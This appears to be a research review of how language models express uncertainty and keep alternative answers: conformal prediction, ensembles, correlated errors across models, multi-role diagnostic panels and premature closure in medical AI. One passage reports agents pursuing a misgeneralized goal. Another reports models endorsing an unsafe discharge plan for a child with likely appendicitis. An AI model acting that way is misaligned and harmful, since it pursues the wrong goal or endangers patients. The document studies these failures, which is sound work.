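Raising the temperature can't bring the sampled odds to the target. A model gives each possible token a score, and the odds of token A over token B are e^(*g*/*T*), where *g* is the gap between their scores and *T* is the temperature. For some targets the gap was 14 or more. To get odds of 70 to 30 from a gap of 14, *T* would have to be 14/ln(7/3), or about 17, and the service allows at most 2. For OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage, the average distance from the target also grew with training, from 0.24 in the starting model to 0.44 at the end.

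These tests asked for deliberate randomness, unlike a question about a diagnosis. But Jang and colleagues found a similar gap on 100 survey questions, where the aim was to reproduce the spread of real people's opinions. When GPT-4o answered as 100 imaginary respondents, the pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking it once for the whole distribution, without imaginary respondents, reduced the distance to 0.22.

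A sampled set may therefore give the leading hypothesis far too much weight. Frequencies are still informative, as the AUROC results show, because a model with no good grounds for any answer tends to give different answers across samples. A safer approach is to treat the frequencies as scores and use cases with known answers to determine how high an answer must score to be listed.

### Choosing the length of the list with conformal prediction

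Conformal prediction does this check with a guarantee. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses. To calibrate the method, it samples ten answers for each patient and records the share that named the confirmed diagnosis. It then sorts the 99 shares from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2, a new patient's list includes every diagnosis that gets at least two of the ten samples. The patient with the 6, 3 and 1 split gets a list of tuberculosis and pneumonia, and a patient with a 9 and 1 split gets a single diagnosis.

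Such lists contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. To see why, add the new patient to the 99 old ones and rank all 100, from highest to lowest, by the share of samples that named the right diagnosis. If the new patient is no different in kind from the others, each of the 100 places is equally likely, so the new patient has a 90% chance of landing in the top 90 and meeting the cut-off. Ties can only raise that chance. With *n* past cases and a target of 1 − *α*, the cut-off is the share in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

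This argument doesn't require a share of 0.2 to mean a 20% chance. If a model gives one answer far too often, the right diagnosis will have had a low share of the sampled answers for past patients, so the cut-off drops and the lists get longer.

The argument requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. It fails if the hospital changes models without repeating the calibration, or uses its cut-off in a town with very different diseases. The 90% is also an average over patients. If nine in ten patients have a common illness and the lists cover 95% of them, the lists could cover only 45% of patients with rare illnesses and still reach 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90% overall.

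Repeated sampling can miss the right diagnosis. If that happens for ten or more of the 99 patients, the 90th share is zero, and only a list of every possible disease would keep the guarantee. Kirchhof and colleagues note that researchers have used conformal methods less with language models than with classifiers, because a language model doesn't come with a list of its possible answers.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) applied the method to language models. Sets built for 90% coverage covered 94% and 90% of cases not used in the fitting, so the guarantee held in its tests. Before calibration, the entropy of the model's raw word choices was almost uncorrelated with the uncertainty it was supposed to reflect. The results also changed noticeably with the order of the evidence in the prompt. Coverage alone doesn't make a set useful, since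 a list of every disease would always include the right one. Experimenters have separately tested whether sets with a coverage guarantee help people decide.

### Whether a written set matches the sampled one

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Puri and colleagues found that separate replies repeat answers more than a single list written by a model trained to list answers. A model would need less compute if it could write down the set of answers that repeated sampling would produce. Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using their word-guessing measure, SelfReflect, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets of factual questions. Lower scores in the table mean that a report is closer to 50 sampled answers.

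| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked for all the possibilities | Summary of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 98 | 89 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 113 | 97 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 |

Asking Qwen2.5-72B for all the possibilities gave a less faithful picture of its sampled answers than asking for one plain answer. This is partly because the model gave the same answer in every sample on half of the questions, so a single answer described those samples perfectly. When it reasoned about the alternatives first, it mentioned several on 36% of questions even though its samples agreed. The plain answer had the opposite fault on 46% of questions, giving only one answer when the samples varied.

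An unfaithful list can still be useful. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the plain answer contained the truth 71.3% of the time, the list written after reasoning 74.1%, and the summary of samples 76.0%. Evidently, some of the alternatives that the model would almost never have given as its answer were right.

Other studies have compared the probabilities a model writes with its own token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence rose with the probability of its answer in 15 of 16 settings. Its stated confidence was less closely related to the entropy over all the options, and often in the wrong direction. The model's stated confidence in one answer was therefore a better guide to its behaviour than its numbers for the whole set. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) made the same comparison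 for distributions of survey opinions. The token probabilities matched what the model would do but put too much weight on one option. The written percentages captured how a group's opinions were distributed but didn't necessarily match the model's behaviour.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural science tasks, likewise found that most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they wrote the distribution than when they were sampled. Models trained to imitate human behaviour were the exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to write the distribution.

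Kirchhof and colleagues test whether a written report describes the model, using the model's samples as the standard, and find that the report falls short. Jang and colleagues test whether the report describes something outside the model, and find that it is accurate but the samples fall short. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A mismatch between a written and a sampled set doesn't show which of them is wrong.

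*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model on its own samples with hedges added, so that its wording reflects how much its answers vary. A model that gives the same wrong date in every sample would presumably learn to state that date confidently, because its samples don't disagree.

### Training a model to sample and then combine

A model that reads all the sampled answers can compare their reasoning, whereas a vote only counts them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used a method called ParaGator to train one model to write several candidate solutions separately, then read them and write a final one. The final answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right, and the candidates earn a group reward based on pass@k.

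The group reward weakens the usual pressure towards a single solution. Suppose the model writes eight candidates, two of them correct, and *k* is four. A random group of four includes a correct answer with probability 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The method's formula then gives each correct candidate an advantage of 0.21 and each wrong one −0.07. If five of the eight are correct, every group of four includes a correct one, so all the advantages are zero. Ordinary training would keep reinforcing the correct candidates, and would therefore reinforce whichever solution is already the most common.

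The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| What the training rewarded | First attempt | After three rounds of combining |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts only | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Combining only | 19.7% | 31.5% |
| Both, each answer scored separately | 24.9% | 27.5% |
| Both, with candidates scored as a group (ParaGator) | 26.2% | 34.0% |

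The last two rows differ only in how the candidates are rewarded, so the group reward seems to account for the gain. The group reward helped less reliably with a model that had already been trained extensively. With that model, ParaGator scored higher on competition mathematics (61.4% against 58.9%) but slightly lower on scientific problems (58.1% against 58.7%).

In tests with existing models, Aggarwal and colleagues found that the combined answer never beat the first round's pass@4, and they concluded that a model can't build a right solution out of wrong ones. But the model they trained only to combine answers reached 31.5%, above its first-round pass@4 of 27.4%, perhaps because several rounds draw on more than four first attempts. The limit also matters less for open-ended tasks, where answers can be partly right. *KARL* (2026), which describes a model trained to search for information,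 reports that on one benchmark, combining five attempts produced a better answer than any of the five 23.7% of the time.

ParaGator's training preserves the alternatives only until the model has used them to produce one final answer. The user receives that answer without a probability and can't tell whether the candidates behind it agreed.

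## Keeping alternatives with several models or several roles

One model might give an answer that another never gives, however many times it is asked. An ensemble is a group of models, or of trained variants of one model, whose answers a user or program compares or combines. Its members can supply rival hypotheses, and their disagreement can serve as a warning.

Suppose one model gives the patient who was coughing up blood a 0.9 probability of tuberculosis and 0.1 of pneumonia, and a second model gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each disease, the same as if both models were undecided, but a doctor should treat the two cases differently. Finding out why two confident models disagree might settle the diagnosis, but if both are undecided, the doctor probably needs another test.

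### Disagreement between members and doubt within them

Entropy, measured here in bits, can tell these cases apart:

entropy of the average prediction
= average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement.

A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

| Members' probabilities for tuberculosis | Total | Doubt within members | Disagreement |
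|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard. Researchers usually treat the uncertainty within members as aleatoric and the disagreement between them as epistemic, because more data should reduce the disagreement. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the disagreement term as a measure of how much the prediction would change if one knew which member was correct.

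*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that the disagreement term measures conflict rather than ignorance. If half the members give tuberculosis a probability of 1 and half give pneumonia a probability of 1, the disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. If the members' probabilities for tuberculosis are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the disagreement is only about 0.28 bits, even though the ensemble has learned nothing about the patient.

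The case in the last row of the table is a bigger problem in practice. If the patient has pneumonia, both models are confidently wrong and the disagreement is still zero. This will often happen when an ensemble's members are too alike. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a kind of ensemble that uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their parameters. On images of handwritten digits, its four members almost never disagreed, even when the images were distorted or unfamiliar. Separately trained networks disagreed much more.

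### Training members to disagree

Separate training doesn't help if every model learns the same shortcut. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can do well on these images by looking for the drain, but it will miss untreated patients. Training it several times may well produce several drain detectors, because networks tend to learn the most conspicuous feature that predicts the label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a toy problem to show that a model that has learned the wrong feature can be highly confident where it is wrong.

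Lee and colleagues explain their method, DivDis, with training photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could label all of these correctly using either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which must label the training photographs correctly. It also uses unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will be deployed, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. On these, it penalizes the mutual information between each pair of heads, which is how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.

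If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an animal head and a background head agree on half the photographs. Knowing one head's answer then doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads share 1 bit, and so do two heads that always give opposite answers. DivDis doesn't simply reward disagreement because a head that inverts another still relies on the same feature. An optional third term keeps a head from labeling every new photograph a cow.

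People then label a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right. One labeled photograph, such as one of a cow in the desert, can be enough to choose the head.

The researchers tested this on bird photographs in which every training waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using new labels to choose the better network raised that only to 36.0% because neither network did well. DivDis, which used new labels to choose between two heads, scored 82.4%.

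DivDis needs unlabelled examples in which the competing features predict different labels. It doesn't always outperform other methods. On a set of celebrity faces with a weaker shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it on worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

Some later work uses trained disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs, without choosing between the hypotheses. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) treats unlabelled examples on which the heads conflict as outliers that belong to none of the known classes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to classify clean remote-sensing images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can flag unfamiliar images. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*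 (2024) instead keeps many heads as a set of hypotheses and, without retraining, gives more weight to those that fit a few new examples. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimizing some of the losses used to produce disagreement need not maximize the disagreement itself, and proposes a replacement loss.

### When training fits two goals equally well

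The same ambiguity can arise about a system's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known experiment in which a game-playing agent earned a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was nearly always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the training levels couldn't distinguish the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when training is ambiguous between two goals, the resulting agent may competently pursue the wrong one in new situations.

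An ensemble could in principle retain both goals as candidates. One member would head for the coin and another for the end of the level, and a person would choose between them after seeing a level where they behave differently. Lee and colleagues tested classifiers, so this is an extrapolation. The approach also requires access to such a level before the agent is in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different remedy that has the same requirement and also assumes that the reward is reliable in those levels.

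Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried something similar with language models. They wanted to extract a model's judgement of what is true without human labels. Such a method may instead find a more conspicuous feature, such as whether a statement is left-wing or right-wing. They hoped that at least one of many predictors would track the truth, so they combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes of the model's internal activity.

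This helped in some cases. In a test of whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, every method except ensembles built from one kind of probe followed political leaning more closely than fact. But no method worked reliably across all the tests, and in a weighted sum the other members can outweigh the only one that is right. Choosing one member, as DivDis does, avoids this but needs some trustworthy labels.

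### How often different models make the same mistake

Most users who want several opinions ask language models from different companies instead of training an ensemble, and hope that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models on 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models on 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

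Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore overlap more.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that Llama-3.1-70B rarely repeated Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. That finding includes questions that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can correct many of the first model's errors and still tend to give the same wrong answer when it doesn't.

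Some errors that models share come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such agreement is rare. All the models failed on 160 questions, but on most of those they gave several different answers.

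Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Choosing a less similar pair, with *ρ* at 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while keeping *ρ* at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

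Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a user choosing a second model, its accuracy seems to matter more than which company made it.

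They also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses the error.

### What agreement is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *φ*, the number is

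*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

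The correct answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found that this disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main set.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 to be typical for people.

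Voting may still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing answers by agreement between models can work better than using models trained to grade each step of a solution. It identifies uncorrelated errors between the models as the decisive condition.

### What a pooled list can still contain

A list that pools several models' answers, like one that pools repeated samples from one model, can keep a right answer that loses the vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Many pooled lists would therefore be short, with the right answer and one common wrong answer, and the number of models that chose each would be a poor guide to which is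 right.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses *β* for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or any other method, can be right on at most 1 − *β* of the questions. A list that pools all the models' answers includes the right answer on that same share of questions.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine *β*. Two cases with three models and four questions show this. In the first, each model fails alone on one question and all three fail on the fourth. In the second, each pair fails together on one question and no model fails on the fourth. In both cases each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But *β* is 25% in the first case and zero in the second.

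Chen measured *β*, the share of questions that every model fails, for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. On graduate-level science questions, *β* was 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers. This figure is more relevant to open questions such as a diagnosis, because with multiple choice one of 67 models can easily pick the right option by luck.

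### One model playing several roles

A single model can also imitate a panel. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known medical example, Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with probabilities and updates it after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist looks for errors and inconsistencies. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

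Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient. A second model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the system requests it. If the file doesn't contain the requested result, the second model makes up a plausible one. A third model grades the final diagnosis. The 21 physicians in the comparison worked only on the 56 newest cases.

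| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One patient had drunk hand sanitizer in the hospital. With a plain prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, the Dr. Hypothesis role suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel then asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

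For o3, the clearest benefit of using a single panel was lower cost. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the gain from running several panels was. Weaker models improved more. The comparison with physicians is less informative than it looks, because they were all generalists and the researchers barred them from using search engines or other outside sources. The test included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The main measures were diagnostic accuracy and cost, which don't show whether Dr. Hypothesis's probabilities were reliable.

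Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the system look for contrary evidence, based on cases they read by hand. But their main comparison changes the whole procedure, so it can't isolate the effect of either role. Telling a model to object may not do much by itself. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled an 8-billion-parameter model eight times per medical question. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of those. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed the majority answer on none of the 746. When they also retrieved documents that argued against the agreed answer, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed across three sets of questions, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The documents worked nearly as well with a neutral instruction.

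Dr. Challenger can propose tests that bring in new evidence, which may be why the role is useful. Results from two other diagnostic systems are consistent with this. In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), a planning stage raised accuracy on 1,000 heart cases from 75.4% to 86.7%, and accuracy was 86.3% after adding a debate between an "angel" and a "devil". *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that edits the findings in a case to see how the diagnosis would change. Removing that step cut accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, more than removing the role-playing did, but the test had only 30 cases.

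*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) scored both the diagnosis its system chose and the best candidate the system had considered. Across 100 cases, the chosen diagnoses scored 79.2 and the best candidates 89.2, so the system sometimes had a better answer on its list than the one it gave.

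## Premature closure as answering before the evidence suffices

A list of good alternatives doesn't help a patient if the doctor acts on the first entry before checking the others. Physicians who study diagnostic error call this premature closure, which means committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) adapts a list of diagnostic errors from the physician Pat Croskerry that distinguishes premature closure from anchoring and search satisficing. With the patient who was coughing up blood, a doctor who sticks to tuberculosis after the tests suggest another diagnosis is anchoring. One who starts treatment for tuberculosis before the tests come back has closed prematurely. One who confirms tuberculosis and never looks for a tumour as well is search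 satisficing, which means ending the search at the first plausible explanation.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the term to language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. Their definition covers choosing an answer, giving specific medical guidance or following an unsafe instruction when the available information doesn't support a safe response. The model should instead have asked a question, abstained, sent the patient to urgent care or refused.

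### Confidence, abstention and habit

Hu and colleagues use premature closure as a worked example for their framework, which treats many failures of language models as kinds of miscalibration. High confidence in a wrong diagnosis is semantic miscalibration. Failing to see that asking or abstaining would be better is metacognitive miscalibration. If a model also systematically favours common diagnoses over other plausible ones, distributional miscalibration may be involved.

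These faults can occur separately. A model that correctly gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40 and then prescribes drugs for it has closed too early without being overconfident. If it wrongly gives tuberculosis 0.95 but still orders the test, it is overconfident but hasn't yet settled on a diagnosis. A model might also name the most common disease even after reading a complete record, when no further evidence is available. Training that improves a model's stated confidence therefore won't necessarily change when it commits to an answer. Hu and colleagues note that a model may express low confidence and answer anyway because the way it decides favours responding.

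Failure to abstain is also broader than premature closure as physicians use the term. A model that doesn't know an obscure person's date of birth should say so, but it has no further evidence to gather. In the case of the coughing patient, more evidence is available and would help. Handler and colleagues' definition covers both situations, which affects what their tests measure.

### Exam questions without a right answer

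Handler and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a set drawn from medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set and mixed them with the unaltered ones. The models could choose an option or abstain. Choosing any option on an altered question counted as premature closure.

The table shows how often each model closed prematurely, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt. The last two rows come from tests with open-ended questions.

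| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

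On the exam questions, the safety prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. Four of the five models lost an average of only 1.0 percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered questions. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost noticeably more accuracy on the unaltered ones, so some of its improvement came from abstaining too readily. Newer models did not do consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an option most often, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro least often.

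This test probably does not measure premature closure. The description of the patient is complete, so a good doctor could work out the diagnosis and see that it is missing from the options. Further medical tests would not change the right response, which is to reject the whole list. The result is better evidence that these models give the remainder option, "none of the above", too little weight, even when the instructions allow it.

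### Open questions and the tremor case

The open-ended test comes closer. Handler and colleagues selected 861 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. In 181, the user left out important context but nothing suggested danger. Another 180 also lacked context and were possibly urgent. A further 250 called for a hedged answer or a question from the model, and the last 250 contained everything a model needed to answer.

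On average, models closed prematurely on 81% of the low-risk questions with missing context and 19% of the possibly urgent ones. They seem to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information. The overall average of 30% understates the problem because it includes 250 complete questions, for which a direct answer could never count as premature closure. Excluding them raises the average to about 42% over the remaining 611 questions.

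Here the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care in emergencies and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. It lowered the overall rates by 4 to 8 percentage points. It did not seem to make models more reluctant to answer the complete questions, where they asked for clarification or referred the user elsewhere 3.5% of the time under both prompts. The reported figures are based on GPT-5.4's judgments, and GPT-5.4 also had the lowest rate on this test. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it reasonably well (a kappa of 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

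Physicians wrote the 191 adversarial requests to provoke bad answers. One describes a five-year-old with fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and several other signs of appendicitis, and asks for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The evidence for appendicitis was strong, and some of the models that failed had recognized it. They went along with a dangerous request, which is a serious failure but different from settling on a diagnosis too soon.

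In Handler and colleagues' example of closure on a low-risk question, a patient reported recurrent hand tremors and gave little other information. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 wrote a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

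The first reply listed many possible causes, as a physician would to avoid premature closure. The judge still labeled it premature closure because it was a direct answer that didn't seek clarification, and the judge gave all such answers that label when a low-risk question lacked context. The second reply may well have been better for the patient, but it gave less information about the alternatives.

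A model can therefore list alternatives without withholding commitment, and vice versa. It can name three diagnoses and prescribe treatment for the first, or name only tuberculosis and ask for a diagnostic test before acting. Puri and colleagues trained their model to write three diagnoses with probabilities. If it had answered the tremor question in that format, it would have failed this test however good its list was. A fair measure would separately record which alternatives the model keeps open and what it does or recommends.

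### Marking the turn at which the evidence suffices

Judging whether a model answered too early requires knowing when the evidence became sufficient. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that defines this point for each case. They split 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and paired each correct diagnosis with nine plausible rivals. A model receives one finding per turn and must either wait or give a final diagnosis. The evidence is sufficient once it rules out all nine rivals, which happens on turn 21 on average.

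Three language models marked that turn independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 of the cases and judged 94% of them accurately annotated. When the reviewers marked the turn themselves, their choices typically differed by just under one turn.

The last two columns of the table cover only the cases in which a model originally answered too early. They compare the accuracy of those early answers with the model's accuracy when the researchers blocked any diagnosis before the marked turn.

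| Model | Answered too early | Never answered | Accuracy of early answers | Accuracy after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 18.1% | 32.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 8.9% | 47.1% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 69.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 30.9% | 45.5% | 77.0% |

Qwen3-8B's early answers were about as accurate as picking one of the ten diagnoses at random. Blocking replaced each early diagnosis with a decision to wait and left the diagnosis out of the conversation. From the marked turn on, the model could answer or keep waiting. Across all nine models, blocking corrected 33% to 51% of the affected cases and introduced errors in 2% to 6%.

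Lack of medical knowledge explains only part of the early errors. Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had given a wrong diagnosis too early, showed it the evidence up to the marked turn in a fresh conversation, and recorded the probability it gave each candidate. The correct diagnosis ranked first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. This measures only how the model ranked the candidates, and it might still have waited or submitted a different diagnosis. But the results of the blocking experiment, which did count submitted diagnoses, also suggest that lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation.

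When Feng and colleagues let seven models reason before each decision, all seven answered early more often, in 94% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3% of cases, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Shuffling the findings that came before the marked turn also changed the final outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons.

The exact rates depend on how early answers are counted and, evidently, on details of the set-up. If an answer up to two turns early counts as on time, Qwen3.8-27B's early rate falls from 36.6% to 21.0%. Kimi-K2.6 answered too early in 17.0% of cases in the main comparison but in 49.6% as the baseline for a later experiment on the same benchmark.

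The benchmark's standard for sufficient evidence is also too strict for some medical decisions. In the benchmark, waiting does no harm and the next finding always arrives. But a doctor who suspects meningitis treats it before ruling out nine other diagnoses, because the delay could kill the patient. Whether evidence suffices depends on which diagnoses are still possible, how much harm a mistake would do, and how burdensome the next test would be.

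### Stopping the search too soon

In a real consultation, clinicians get evidence only if they ask for it. Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models under this condition on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to long-term treatment planning, and a model could request evidence one item at a time before giving its diagnosis, main alternatives and treatment plan.

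Models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Many therefore planned treatment without the molecular and genetic results it depended on. Models that gathered more of the information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), but this doesn't prove that asking more would have helped those that gathered less, since better models may be better at both. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

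The models did worst at naming alternative diagnoses. They averaged 43.6% for the differential diagnosis and 66.6% for the leading diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues warn that the list of alternatives is the most subjective part of the grading, but it was the weakest area for all 32 models.

Many models also settled on a diagnosis that was right but too general. Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, about half no longer earned full marks in the third, usually because the model kept the right disease, such as acute myeloid leukaemia, but did not add the subtype that the new results indicated.

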